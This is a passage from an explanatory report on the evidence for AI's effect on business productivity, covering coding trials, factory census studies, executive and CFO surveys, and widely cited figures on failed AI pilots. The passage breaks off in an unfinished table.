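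Other time savings don't raise output because a later step can't keep up. Suppose a software team writes 50 changes a week and its reviewers can check 50. If AI lets the developers write 60, the firm still releases 50, and ten wait for review. Reviewers may even check fewer changes, because each one may contain more code. Becker and colleagues found that developers with access to AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take. Writing code also makes up only 25% to 35% of software development, according to a blog post by Dubach (2026). At 30%, doubling coding speed shortens the whole job by 15%.

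Finally, staff may use the time to do better work. In the Department for Work and Pensions trial, Markson reports, 73% of participants said the quality of their output had improved. A government department doesn't sell its briefings, so better ones have no market price. A company benefits only if better work wins customers or prevents expensive mistakes. A report on hours saved would leave out both effects, as well as any fall in quality, as with the faster but worse slides.

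No trial described here measures the full path from time saved on a task to money earned by the firm, so Forrester's 50% pass-through rate remains an assumption. Firms with a backlog of paying customers should expect a higher rate than firms with a fixed amount of internal paperwork.

### What AI agents change

Agents are AI tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. In METR's second trial, developers often worked on something else while the agent ran, which makes "time saved on a task" harder to define. Suppose a bug fix takes two hours by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes describing the problem, waits 40 minutes, and spends 20 minutes reviewing the result. The fix is finished a third sooner, but the developer's own time falls by two thirds, provided they use the wait for other work. A firm that tracks only the time each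 task takes from start to finish would miss half the saving.

Agents also change which tasks people do. Some developers told METR that they now chose work that suited AI, and one described jobs that would take a person 20 hours but an agent two. Business cases misvalue such jobs. For example, a firm that pays staff $50 an hour would not spend $1,000 on 20 hours of work for a job worth $500. If an agent cuts the staff time to two hours, the job becomes worthwhile, and the firm gains $400 before the cost of the agent. A calculation based on time saved would give a gain of $900. The Department for Business and Trade's method, which treats new tasks as a pure loss, would give a loss of $100.

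The trials of 2024 and early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how much time current tools can save. Their findings on usage and pass-through probably still apply better, since both depend heavily on training, managers and the amount of other work available. Suppose agents let the example firm save 60% of the time on a quarter of its work, and checking takes 3% of each user's week. With the same licence price, 60% of staff using the tool and 50% pass-through, the yearly benefit rises from $1.2 million to $3.6 million and the NPV to about $8.8 million. If reviewers can't keep up and pass-through drops to 20%, the NPV is $0.6 million.

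## What company records show after firms adopt AI

Most trials of AI tools end before any effect on a firm's finances can be seen. Economists also use census returns, company accounts or government registers to compare the sales, jobs and productivity of firms that used AI with those of other firms. The main difficulty is that early adopters tend to be larger and better run already, so any differences may not be due to AI.

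### Lower productivity at American factories

The most detailed evidence comes from American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to add AI questions to a compulsory survey of factories for 2021. About 28,500 plants reported whether they used AI in six kinds of work, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and which technologies they used, such as machine vision. An estimated 23% of American plants used some AI.

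The researchers turned the answers into an index and compared it with each plant's value added, which is roughly its sales minus the materials, energy and services it buys. The table gives the difference in value added for a plant whose AI use is one standard deviation higher. Each row keeps the controls from the rows above it and adds more:

| Characteristics held constant | Difference in value added |
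|---|---|
| Use of other data analysis tools | +10% |
| Spending on computers and cloud services | +8% |
| Size, industry, energy use, other plants in the firm | +0.6% |
| Management practices, staff education, type of production | −0.4% |
| Age of the plant | −0.3% |
| Buildings and machinery | −1.3% |

AI users look 10% better in the first row mostly because they are bigger. They have no clear advantage over similar plants. When the comparison also accounts for buildings and machinery, AI users' total factor productivity (TFP) is 1.33% lower, with a margin of error that puts the gap between almost zero and about 2.6%.

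This method can correct only for differences that the Census Bureau measured. If firms that use AI are also better in ways that nobody recorded, the true loss is larger than 1.33%.

### Where the 44% loss comes from

To deal with unrecorded differences, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a plant's productivity only by changing how much AI it uses. The survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and about 12% cited a lack of AI expertise. The instrument is based on which managers did not give this reason.

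Plants that did not complain used 0.083 standard deviations more AI than similar plants that did. Their value added was also 0.064 lower on a logarithmic scale, or about 6%. If AI is the only reason for that gap, then

effect of one standard deviation of AI use = −0.064 / 0.083 = −0.77

This is a 54% fall in labour productivity. Total factor productivity (TFP), which also accounts for buildings and machinery, falls by 44%. The same method gives a profit loss of about $11 million a year, equal to the entire profit of the average plant in the sample.

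The 44% estimate is a small gap scaled up about twelvefold, because the instrument shifts AI use by only a twelfth of a standard deviation. It also applies only to the plants whose decision depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. At the other plants, managers either wanted AI enough to hire any experts they lacked or saw no use for it.

The plants in between were more likely than average to belong to a multi-plant firm and to spend heavily on cloud computing. But they were 60% less likely to be highly digitalised and about half as likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters. Many of them probably adopted AI before they had good data for it. McElheran and colleagues do not consider the estimate typical of well-prepared adopters.

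The estimate also assumes that the complaint is linked to productivity only through AI use. Managers who have never considered AI have no reason to complain about missing expertise, so the plants that complain may be more ambitious and therefore more productive. The researchers tested the assumption on two groups in which the complaint does not predict AI use: workshops that make small custom orders and single-plant firms. In these groups, complaining and non-complaining plants were about equally productive, as the assumption implies. This makes the objection less likely but does not rule it out, because ambitious managers may also be rarer in those groups.

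McElheran and colleagues followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012, when they assume almost none used AI, to 2017. They compared each firm with its own past, which removes the effect of any constant advantage it had over other firms. A firm with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had about 2% lower productivity and 2.6% lower sales than it would otherwise have had. For an ordinary factory, a loss of 1% to 2% is much more plausible than a loss of 44%.

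### Recovery, age and lost routines

The same firms did better afterwards, following the dip and rise of the productivity J-curve. Firms whose AI use in 2017 was one standard deviation higher had 0.8% more job growth between 2017 and 2021, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. Their sales grew 0.5% more and their sales per worker 0.3% more.

A 0.5% gain in sales offsets less than a fifth of the 2.6% lost by 2017. These records don't show how long the dip lasts, because the survey did not ask when each firm adopted AI. By 2017, some firms may have been past their worst point and others may not have reached it.

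Older firms suffered more. The estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply that

effect of one standard deviation of AI use on productivity = 0.079 − 0.031 × ln(age of the firm in years)

The effect of adopting AI is a gain of about 3% for a five-year-old firm, zero at 13 years, a loss of 2% at 25 and a loss of 4% at 50. The average firm in the sample was 25 years old. Firms trying to grow through new products or markets also lost less than others, but firms competing on low cost did not.

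The age effect seems to arise partly because old factories depend on routines that AI disrupts. At plants more than 25 years old, greater AI use was associated with a large fall in structured management, which includes regular reviews of performance figures with shop-floor workers and production targets that everyone knows. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this fall accounts for about half of the productivity loss at those plants. The April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* estimated about a third. Both figures are rough, because the estimated fall in structured management relies on the same instrument as the 44% estimate, and the researchers took the value of these practices from other studies, including an experiment in Indian factories.

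The plants also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the dip reflects real disruption and not just investment that the accounts leave out. The half-finished goods are the best evidence of disruption, because a factory that runs smoothly needs fewer of them. The new robots are investment, though, and the records can't show how much of the other lost output went into improving processes.

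A single plant's accounts can also mislead. Using the same instrument, the researchers estimate that AI at one plant raised labour productivity at the firm's other plants by about 40%. That estimate is probably as inflated as the 44%, but if the effect is positive, the plant that adopts AI bears the cost while the other plants record part of the benefit.

The growth figures cover only firms that survived to 2021, which makes the recovery look better than it was. All the data on AI use predate ChatGPT. The factories used AI to inspect parts and schedule production, which can mean rearranging a production line, whereas a firm can give its office staff a chat assistant in an afternoon. The dip might be shallower or shorter for chat assistants, but these records can't show whether it is.

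### Growth without higher productivity

Larger American companies did much better over a similar period. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used employees' CVs to measure the share of staff with AI skills at 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector. Between 2010 and 2018, companies whose share rose by one standard deviation more than others' increased their sales by an extra 19.5% (about 2% a year), their employment by an extra 18% and their stock market value by an extra 22%.

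Babina and colleagues tested whether companies that hired AI workers would have grown faster anyway. These companies had not been growing faster beforehand, and their extra growth began only two to three years after the hiring. The researchers also used an instrument based on where companies recruited. Some universities were strong in AI research long before businesses took an interest in it, so companies that already hired from them could find AI specialists more easily in the 2010s. With all controls included, this method gives extra sales growth of about 32%, although the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from 19.5%.

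Companies that recruit from leading universities might do well even without AI, so Babina and colleagues controlled for recruitment from universities with high overall rankings or strong computer science departments. This removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but a company's recruiting links could still reflect good management that rankings don't capture.

AI-hiring companies registered about 13% more trademarks and 23% more product patents, which suggests that their extra sales came from new products. The extra sales did not come from doing the same work with fewer people, since sales per worker and total factor productivity did not change and costs rose about as much as sales. Babina and colleagues warn that the 2% a year is not a return on AI spending, because developing products takes other investment too.

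Suppose a company's business case forecasts that AI will let it serve the same customers with 5% fewer staff. If its sales and staff both grow by 18% instead, the project may be a success, but the company won't make the saving it forecast. The 22% rise in market value is not a realised benefit either, because a share price partly reflects investors' forecasts of future profits.

### A 4% gain in Europe

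In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) matched an investment survey with the accounts of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% in the short run. The productivity gains went mainly to medium and large firms. Employment didn't change, and wages rose at the firms that adopted.

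To address selection, the researchers assign each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms. A well-run German manufacturer may adopt AI because it is well run, but its good management can't have caused American firms to adopt. According to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, the researchers matched firms on characteristics including sector, size and investment intensity. The method is vulnerable to anything that affects the same kind of firm in both regions. If demand for engineering software rises worldwide, software firms in both regions may adopt AI and become more productive, and the estimated effect of AI could include the effect of that demand.

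Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment and software to use. If capital makes up 30% of a firm's costs, 13% more capital per worker raises output per worker by about 4%, even if total factor productivity (TFP) doesn't change. That 4% is a gain before the cost of the extra capital, which a business case also has to include.

*AI and Productivity*, by Acharya, Shao and Xu, reports a bigger effect among 2,600 American companies that hold patents. It dates each company's adoption by when the company installed AI products, then compares the change in TFP at adopters with the change at companies that had not adopted. Their slides, *AI, Productivity, Innovation* (2026), put the rise in adopters' TFP at 8.87% and the fall among non-adopters at 0.7%. This design removes any constant advantage that adopters have, but a company may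 install AI just as it starts a wider push for growth. The fall among non-adopters also suggests that some of the gain came at rivals' expense. Avoiding that loss is a benefit to a company deciding whether to adopt, but not to the economy as a whole.

### The S&P 500 since ChatGPT

The studies above rely largely on data from before generative AI spread. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 2016 to 2025. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-5-mini, to score 510 of the largest American companies on what they wrote about AI in their annual reports, from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI at the core of the company's strategy and financial performance). In 2025, 11% scored 5 and 10% scored 4 (AI used in production).

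Yu and colleagues found no significant link between the score and revenue per employee. Profit margins differed, at least outside the technology sector. Companies at the pilot stage had margins 2.7 percentage points lower than companies with a score of 1, and companies with a score of 5 had margins 12.6 points higher. Yu and colleagues call this a J-curve, but it compares stages of adoption, not years since adoption, so it doesn't show that a company with lower margins at the pilot stage will later recover.

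The study compares each company with itself over time and with others in the same year. It describes the results as correlations, because profitable companies can better afford AI. When the comparison is limited to companies in the same sector and year, the dip at the pilot stage is no longer statistically significant, and the advantage at a score of 5 grows to 15 points.

That advantage is weak evidence because it rests on only 19 companies outside the technology sector and because the scoring partly determines the result. A company gets a 5 only if it describes AI as central to its financial performance. A company that tried AI just as hard and lost money on it would be unlikely to write that, so the top group probably leaves out the failures.

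### Firms that buy AI and firms that build it

Many firms buy AI instead of developing it, and the studies that separate the two are less encouraging for buyers. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI in firms, only six of which compare ways of obtaining it. One of the six, by Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli, links a French survey of technology use in 2018 with official business registers. It found that firms that developed their own AI were more productive even after corrections for selection, while firms that bought it were not.

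Fontanelli and co-authors also found that French firms' productivity growth became more volatile when they used AI, mainly among firms that bought it. A business case for bought AI should therefore give a wider range of results, and an average gain from firms that built their own systems is a poor basis for it.

Other studies of linked records suggest that selection matters a lot. Calvino and co-authors studied 15 OECD countries between 2019 and 2023 and found that much of the productivity advantage of firms using AI was explained by skilled staff and other technology, which the firms often had before they adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish registers offer no evidence on this, because their financial data end too early to show output.

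### Why the findings conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Aldasoro and colleagues report labour productivity (output per worker), while McElheran and colleagues report total factor productivity (TFP). In the factory data, the loss grows from 0.3% to 1.3% when the comparison includes buildings and machinery. European firms could have achieved their 4% gain in output per worker just by buying more equipment, with no change in TFP.

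The units also differ. The European figure compares adopting AI with not adopting it, while the American studies use standard deviations, one of an index of AI use and the other of the share of AI specialists. The figures of 4%, 19.5% and −1.33% are therefore not comparable unless converted to a common unit.

The measured share of firms using AI depends on how "using AI" is defined. Castellacci cites a study in which 7% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services and 17% said they used it in any part of the business. Among American factories in 2021, the share was 23% with the full set of questions and 13% when McElheran and colleagues counted only specific technologies. A narrow definition puts some AI users in the comparison group, which makes any effect, good or bad, look smaller.

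Company size explains another part of the difference between studies. Babina and colleagues found no extra growth in the smallest third of their companies, and Aldasoro and colleagues found the largest gains at medium and large firms. Large firms have more data and can spread the cost of a system over more sales. The factory study includes many small firms that stock market data leave out. But large firms also tend to be old, and age made the losses worse in manufacturing, so a firm can't predict its results from size alone.

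Gains also depend on time since adoption. Babina and colleagues found no growth for two years and steady growth after that. This fits the dip and recovery at factories but not the European study, which found a short-run gain. The results may differ because the European data run to 2024 and so include AI tools that are quicker to install.

What firms use AI for probably explains a good part of the remaining difference, but few studies record it. By Castellacci's count, only four of the 44 do, and only one compares uses. In that study of French firms between 2018 and 2020, the effects were positive for IT security and slightly negative for administrative work, so an average across all uses is a poor guide to either.

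### What the records can say about forecasts

These studies measure gains against similar firms but do not record how much each firm had forecast, so nobody can calculate a benefit shortfall from them. The S&P 500 study comes closest, because a score of 4 requires the company to mention an expected financial result such as lower costs. It does not record the size of the expected result.

Some managers in the factory survey said that their plant used AI widely or increasingly, and McElheran and colleagues reason that these managers expected the largest gains. Their plants used much more AI, but the extra use did not make them measurably more productive. The margin of error allows anything from a small loss to a gain of about 16%, so the managers' high expectations may still have been justified.

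The records are most relevant to business cases for what they show about timing. A forecast that counts the full benefit from the first day conflicts with the factory results and with the two-to-three-year lag at listed companies. For the example firm with 1,000 office staff, a two-year delay would cut the project's value by more than half. Given the European gain, such a delay is better treated as a risk to plan for than as a certainty.

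The benefits forecast for most individual projects are too small for these methods to check. If the example firm's $100 million payroll is 60% of its value added, its value added is about $167 million. The forecast benefit of $5 million a year would then raise value added by 3%, and the $1.3 million needed to break even would raise it by 0.8%. The factory study, which covers 28,500 plants, has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way. If every firm in a study that size had the same project, the study could distinguish the full forecast benefit from no benefit, but not breaking even from no benefit. A single firm's accounts are far noisier, because a lost customer or a price rise can easily change value added by more than 3%.

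A firm therefore has to compare its own teams or sites to find out whether its project met the forecast. Statistical offices could cheaply fill the larger gap in evidence across firms. The Census Bureau already asks factories about their AI use and holds their accounts. If it also asked managers what gain they expected and when, researchers could compare those forecasts with the results a few years later, including those of plants that had closed.

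## What executives expected from AI and what they report

Several central banks now ask managers what AI has done for their firm so far and what they expect it to do next, questions that are not in the American factory census. The answers give a past gain and a forecast for the same firms, but for different years.

### Small gains so far, larger ones expected

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect. The average reported gain was 0.29%, while the same executives expected 1.4% over the next three years. Assuming that only firms using AI could notice an effect, about one in six of those firms did.

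Executives' forecasts differ far more across countries than the gains they report so far. Reported gains are between 0.24% and 0.29% in the United States, Britain and Germany, and 0.49% in Australia. Forecast gains are 2.25% in the United States, 1.9% in Britain, and 0.9% in both Germany and Australia. American executives expect roughly eight times their past gain, while Australian executives, who report the largest gain so far, expect less than twice theirs. Executives therefore don't seem to be simply projecting their own experience forward, although four countries are too few to establish a pattern.

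The averages also depend on how the researchers turned five possible answers into numbers. They counted every reported small gain as 2.5%, even if the firm gained only 0.5%. If small changes were typically 1%, the expected average would fall only to about 1.1%, because large gains make up most of it. The past average would fall by more, to between 0.1% and 0.2%. Some executives whose firms gained 0.3% probably answered "no impact", which would lower the averages.

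Much of the forecast gain would have to come from firms that have seen no effect yet. Only 11% of firms report an effect so far, but 40% expect one. The average gain is about 2.6% among firms that report an effect and only rises to about 3.5% among those that expect one, and the way responses were coded makes it hard for either figure to be much lower.

For the example firm with 1,000 office staff, a 1.4% rise in value added would be worth about $2.3 million a year. If the firm got the full gain from the first year, its AI project would have an NPV of about $3.9 million. A 0.29% rise would be worth $0.5 million a year, and the project would lose about $3 million. Neither average describes a typical firm. Most firms report no gain and a few report gains close to what the example firm forecast, so whether the firm gains at all is a bigger concern than the exact size of the gain.

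### Fewer staff or more sales

British executives became more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity during 2025. Between February and April they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5% over three years, and by the winter they expected 1.9%. Over the same months, the cut they expected in their staff numbers grew from 0.8% to 1.4%.

Growth in sales per employee is roughly sales growth minus employment growth, so these answers imply a forecast for sales:

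| British forecast for the next three years | February to April 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee | +1.5% | +1.9% |
| Employment | −0.8% | −1.4% |
| Implied sales | +0.7% | +0.5% |

The fall in implied sales is too small to mean much, given the rough coding. But the whole increase in expected productivity comes from larger expected job cuts. About two thirds of those cuts would come from hiring fewer people.

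This makes the forecast easier to meet, because executives control hiring but not sales. It also makes the forecast harder to interpret once it is met. If a firm leaves 1.4% of its posts empty and its sales stay flat for three years, its sales per employee will rise by about 1.4% whether AI did the work of those posts or the remaining staff worked harder.

In December 2025 the researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees, who expected AI to raise productivity at their employer by 0.9% and employment by 0.5%. American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% and cut employment by 1.2%. The implied sales gains are closer, at about 1.4% for employees and 1% for executives, so the two groups disagree mainly about jobs.

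Executives decide how many people to hire, so their employment forecast is probably better than their employees'. It is less clear whose view of productivity is more reliable. Few employees know their employer's sales per worker, and many probably based their answers on what AI does for their own work. Executives know the sales figures but may not see how their staff use the tools.

### How the question changes the answer

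Yotzov and colleagues warn in slides from June 2026 that estimates of AI use depend on the question, the date, the firms and the person who answers. The same is true of estimates of AI's effects. In a New Zealand government survey of nearly 10,000 businesses, almost 60% of those using AI said it had raised worker productivity, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). Since 52% of the businesses used AI, that is about 31% of all businesses surveyed, nearly three times the 11% that reported any effect on sales per employee in the four-country survey. The gap may be partly because New Zealand's survey is more recent, and partly because a manager can believe that staff work faster without seeing any change in sales.

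An American survey shows the difference within single firms. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, questioned 734 executives, mostly chief financial officers (CFOs), between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker in 2025 and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. They then asked for forecasts of the same measures for 2026.

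The CFOs picked from seven answers, and the researchers again gave each a number. A rise of 1% to 5% counted as 3%, a rise of 5% to 10% as 7.5%, and anything above 10% as 15%. From the revenue and employment answers, they calculated the productivity gain that those answers imply:

Δ ln(Y/L) = Δ ln Y − Δ ln L

Y is the firm's revenue and L is its number of employees. Each Δ ln is the change the CFO attributes to AI, measured in logarithms, and is close to the percentage change when changes are small. For example, if AI raised revenue by 1.5% and cut staff by 0.5%, the implied gain would be about 2%.

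The table sets the CFOs' answers beside those of the American executives in the four-country survey, who answered in November 2025:

| Measure | Gain so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee (Yotzov and colleagues) | 0.24% to 0.29% over three years | 2.25% over three years |
| Implied by revenue and employment (Baslandze and colleagues) | 0.6% in 2025 | 1.8% in 2026 |
| Output per worker, as CFOs reported it (Baslandze and colleagues) | 1.8% in 2025 | 3.0% in 2026 |

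The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta helped run both surveys, and both mostly reached senior managers. Yet one group reported less than 0.3% over three years, while the other reported 1.8% for a single year. Some of the difference may come from who answered. The *Internet Appendix* to the CFO study (2026) reports a response rate of 24% for the full panel, or 45% for the CFOs who had recently taken part, and people with something to say about AI may have been more likely to reply.

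The averages also don't show how few firms have a gain in revenue per employee. In 2025, at least three quarters of the firms had no positive implied gain. In the forecasts for 2026, the median implied gain is zero, while the median forecast for output per worker is 3%. Baslandze and colleagues label the implied 2026 gains of 1.6% at small firms and 2.4% at large ones as medians, but they are almost certainly averages, because weighting them by the number of firms gives the overall average of 1.8%.

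### Late revenue or optimism

CFOs reported productivity gains three times as large as their own answers about revenue and employment imply. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a delay before AI's benefits reach revenue. Staff finish tasks faster or produce better work, but they also spend time experimenting and learning, and customers take time to pay for improvements. The researchers compare the gap to the slow arrival of productivity gains from computers.

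Their best evidence is that the gains CFOs reported for 2025 nearly match the implied gains for 2026, in all four groups of industries. If revenue follows output with a delay of one year, then

implied gain in year t = reported gain in year t − 1

The 1.8% reported for 2025 should then appear in revenue per employee in 2026, and the 3.0% forecast for 2026 should appear in 2027.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks because both numbers come from the same questionnaire. The 1.8% for 2026 is a forecast, so the match shows only that CFOs believe revenue will catch up. A CFO who overestimated the 2025 gain and assumed the revenue would arrive a year later would have given the same answers.

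CFOs may therefore be too optimistic about output per worker, which few firms measure directly. The developers in METR's first trial were too optimistic about their own speed. In an article for The Conversation that Fortune republished as *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma reports that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. McElheran and colleagues also found no measurable link among factory managers, although their margin of error was wide enough to hide a real gain.

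Some of the gap could also be real and permanent, if competition forces firms to pass the gain on to customers through lower prices or if staff use the saved time for better work that the firm doesn't charge for. In these cases the CFO is right about output, but the firm earns nothing extra.

The answer bands might add to the gap, because Baslandze and colleagues counted "little to no change" as zero. A firm whose output per worker rose 1.2% and whose revenue rose 0.8% would be counted as having a reported gain of 3% and an implied gain of zero. But the gap remained when the researchers repeated the calculation with the lower and then the upper end of each band.

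The results for 2026 will help to separate delay from optimism:

| | If revenue was only late | If CFOs were too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Implied gain for 2026 | About 1.8% | Still close to 0.6% |
| Implied gain forecast for 2027 | About 3% | Higher again, with the expected gain moved back a year |

With about 640 answers as spread out as the forecasts were, the average implied gain would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, which should be small enough for a clear comparison. A result near 1.2% would suggest that both explanations are partly right, or that some of the gain was lost to competition and to quality improvements that firms weren't paid for.

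Even a result of 1.8% wouldn't be conclusive, because it would still be the CFOs' own estimate. Company accounts would be a better check. Researchers could test whether revenue per employee grew faster in 2026 at firms that reported a gain in 2025 than at firms that reported none. If the standard deviation of that growth across firms is about 15 percentage points, comparing 300 firms with 300 others would give a margin of error of about 2.4 points. At most about half of the CFOs reported a gain for 2025, so those who did must have reported at least 3.6% on average. This comparison could therefore just about confirm or rule out a gain of that size.

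The kind of gain CFOs expect also makes forecasting harder. Baslandze and colleagues found that implied gains were largest at firms that bought AI to develop products or reach customers, while firms that bought it to cut labour costs had no clear gain. Revenue from a new product depends on what customers and competitors do, so it is harder to forecast than licence fees or staff hours. *AI, productivity, and work*, a summary of the study, concludes that full gains may take time because firms are still learning to use the tools.

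### How well executives forecast

Executives are reasonably good at forecasting the ordinary results of their own firms. Yotzov and colleagues plotted firms' results against forecasts made a year earlier and found a slope of 0.49 for sales growth and 0.47 for employment growth, where perfectly calibrated forecasts would give a slope of 1. If a firm forecast 10 percentage points more sales growth than another, its sales grew about 5 points more on average.

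Forecasts that differ from the average therefore contain real information but need shrinking by about half, much like the noisy project estimates that a firm corrects for selection. Suppose that AI forecasts behave the same way and that the average forecast of 1.4% is right. A firm that expects 7.5% should then plan for

1.4 + 0.49 × (7.5 − 1.4) = 4.4%

The slope doesn't show whether the average is right. If every executive overstated growth by five points, the line would shift but its slope would stay the same.

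In earlier research on the American survey, David Altig and co-authors asked executives for five possible outcomes for their firm and the probability of each. They found that the forecasts predicted actual growth well, and that less certain executives made larger errors. Jose Maria Barrero, who also worked on *Firm Data on AI*, found that managers' sales forecasts were not too high on average. However, their ranges were too narrow, as were those of Bloom's factory managers, and they expected good or bad spells to last longer than those spells did.

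So there is little reason to lower the 1.4% forecast by assuming that managers are always optimistic. Barrero's finding about good and bad spells is more worrying for AI, since it suggests that executives whose early trials went well will expect too much from the next stage.

Chief financial officers (CFOs) have a similar record. Baslandze and colleagues compared CFOs' forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and unit costs with the results in 14 industries from 2022 to 2025, and found a close match. The comparison uses industry averages, in which one firm's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all executives share. In 2021, for example, the CFOs as a group missed the strong recovery from the pandemic. Forecasts of AI could fail in the same way, because executives read the same news and hear from the same vendors.

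Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are still the best people to ask, because they know their own firms and nobody has enough information to predict how AI will affect every part of the economy. This is a good reason to prefer executives' forecasts to an outsider's guess about the same firm, but executives may still be poor at forecasting the effects of a new technology. The researchers also warn that extrapolating from recent years is prone to major errors while AI is changing so fast.

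Executives' skill at forecasting sales comes partly from having last year's figures as a useful starting point, since most of a firm's sales next year will come from customers and products it already has. Few firms have such a starting point for AI, and the AI forecast covers three years instead of one. The respondents also had limited experience with AI tools. On average they used AI for 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at work at all.

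### Which forecasts have fallen due

By December 2026, not one of the AI productivity forecasts in either survey had reached the end of its period and been checked against results:

| Forecast | Period it covers | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| British executives, early 2025: 1.5% | Three years to early 2028 | Not due |
| Executives in four countries, winter 2025–26: 1.4% | Three years to about the start of 2029 | Not due |
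| American CFOs, winter 2025–26: 1.8% implied, 3.0% reported | 2026 | Due at the end of December 2026 |
| Executives' forecasts of total sales and employment | One year at a time | Researchers have checked thousands, but none is about AI |

The difference between 0.29% and 1.4% is therefore not a forecast error, and both numbers could be right if the gains are speeding up. The 0.29% is executives' own estimate of how much AI raised their sales, not a measured result.

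More recently, British firms estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5% over the past three years, according to the Bank of England's November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, quoted in Heaton (2026), *Half a per cent in three years*. The Bank converts this to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. Heaton, who advises companies on technology, stresses that the estimate comes from businesses and not from sceptics. That rules out bias from sceptics, but the firms' own estimate could still be inaccurate.

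British firms had put the past gain at no more than 0.29% the previous winter, so their estimate rose by at least 0.2 points in less than a year. If small gains count as 2.5%, a 0.2-point rise is equivalent to eight firms in every hundred changing their answer from "no impact" to "small gain". The estimate is moving towards the forecast, but a steady path to 1.9% would require about 0.6 points a year, three to six times the pace the Bank of England calculated. Firms can still reach 1.9% if gains accelerate, as they did with electric motors and computers.

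Jonathan Haskel, who used to help set British interest rates, supports allowing for some gain from AI but says in MNI's *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates* that expecting 0.6% a year "is really a lot". In February 2026, the Bank of England forecast that the economy's underlying productivity growth would reach only 0.8% by 2028. If AI supplied 0.6 points of that, everything else that raises productivity would supply just 0.2 points.

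Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey every six months. They scheduled the next round for May to July 2026 and added Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. Repeated rounds can show whether expectations keep rising while reported gains stay small, which would be an early sign of over-optimism.

The first three-year forecast period ends in early 2028. Executives who said in 2025 that they expected a large gain can then report whether they got it, but they may remember their forecast and be reluctant to contradict it. The researchers already match British survey answers to company accounts, so they can also compare sales per employee at firms that expected large gains and firms that expected none.

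## What surveys of failed AI projects measure

Surveys of AI projects by consultancies, research companies and software vendors report more dramatic results than the central banks' averages. The share of organisations without the payoff being measured ranges from 13% to 97%, depending on the publisher. Most of that range comes from different definitions of success and different denominators.

### The 95% from MIT

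The best-known figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a research group at the MIT Media Lab. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, reported in Fortune that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. beSpacific's *MIT report*, which reproduces part of the article, lists 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. NANDA's own report lists interviews with 52 organisations and survey answers from 153 senior leaders, collected at industry conferences. Both also list a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects.

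The NANDA report shows how far organisations got with two kinds of tool:

| Share of organisations that | Custom or specialised AI tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated the tool | 60% | 80% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Implemented it successfully | 5% | 40% |
| Successes as a share of pilots | 25% | 80% |

The 5% is a share of all organisations, including those that never tried a specialised tool. Of the 95 in every 100 counted as failures, 40 never looked at one, 40 looked but ran no pilot, and 15 ran a pilot that went no further. By these numbers, a quarter of the pilots succeeded. But in their summary, the NANDA researchers describe the 5% as a share of pilots, and the headlines repeated this.

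A tool counted as a success if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit. The researchers looked for a return six months after the pilot, which is too early to detect gains as slow as those Babina and colleagues found. The sample is also small, since 5% of 52 organisations is two or three.

NANDA develops ways for AI agents to work together, and its report attributes the failures largely to tools that don't learn or remember, a problem that agents are supposed to solve. This explanation favours NANDA's own research. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes investors treating the report as a judgement on AI as a whole, though the research was narrower.

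### Gartner's 3% and its other figures

Gartner, a research company that sells advice and conference places to executives, announced at its human-resources conference in October 2026 that only 3% of organisations had succeeded in saving money through AI productivity gains. News outlets disagreed about what the 3% had done. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) reported that they had exceeded their savings targets. Moore's *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (2026) reported that they had hit their goals. Kelly's *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* (2026) reported that they had achieved their "desired cost savings", but its headline treated the 3% as all the organisations that had saved anything. A firm that aimed to save $5 million and saved $4 million would count among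 the 3% only under the headline's definition.

TechSpot doesn't give the number of respondents or the period behind the 3%. It mentions 297 chief human-resources officers in connection with a different finding. If they also supplied the 3%, it represents about nine organisations, and human-resources officers don't usually handle company accounts. The test also doesn't count extra sales, so a company that used AI to launch a successful product would be among the other 97%.

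Gartner published at least four other figures within a year of that announcement, and a journalist could present any of them as a failure rate:

| Source | Who or what Gartner counted | What was missing | Share |
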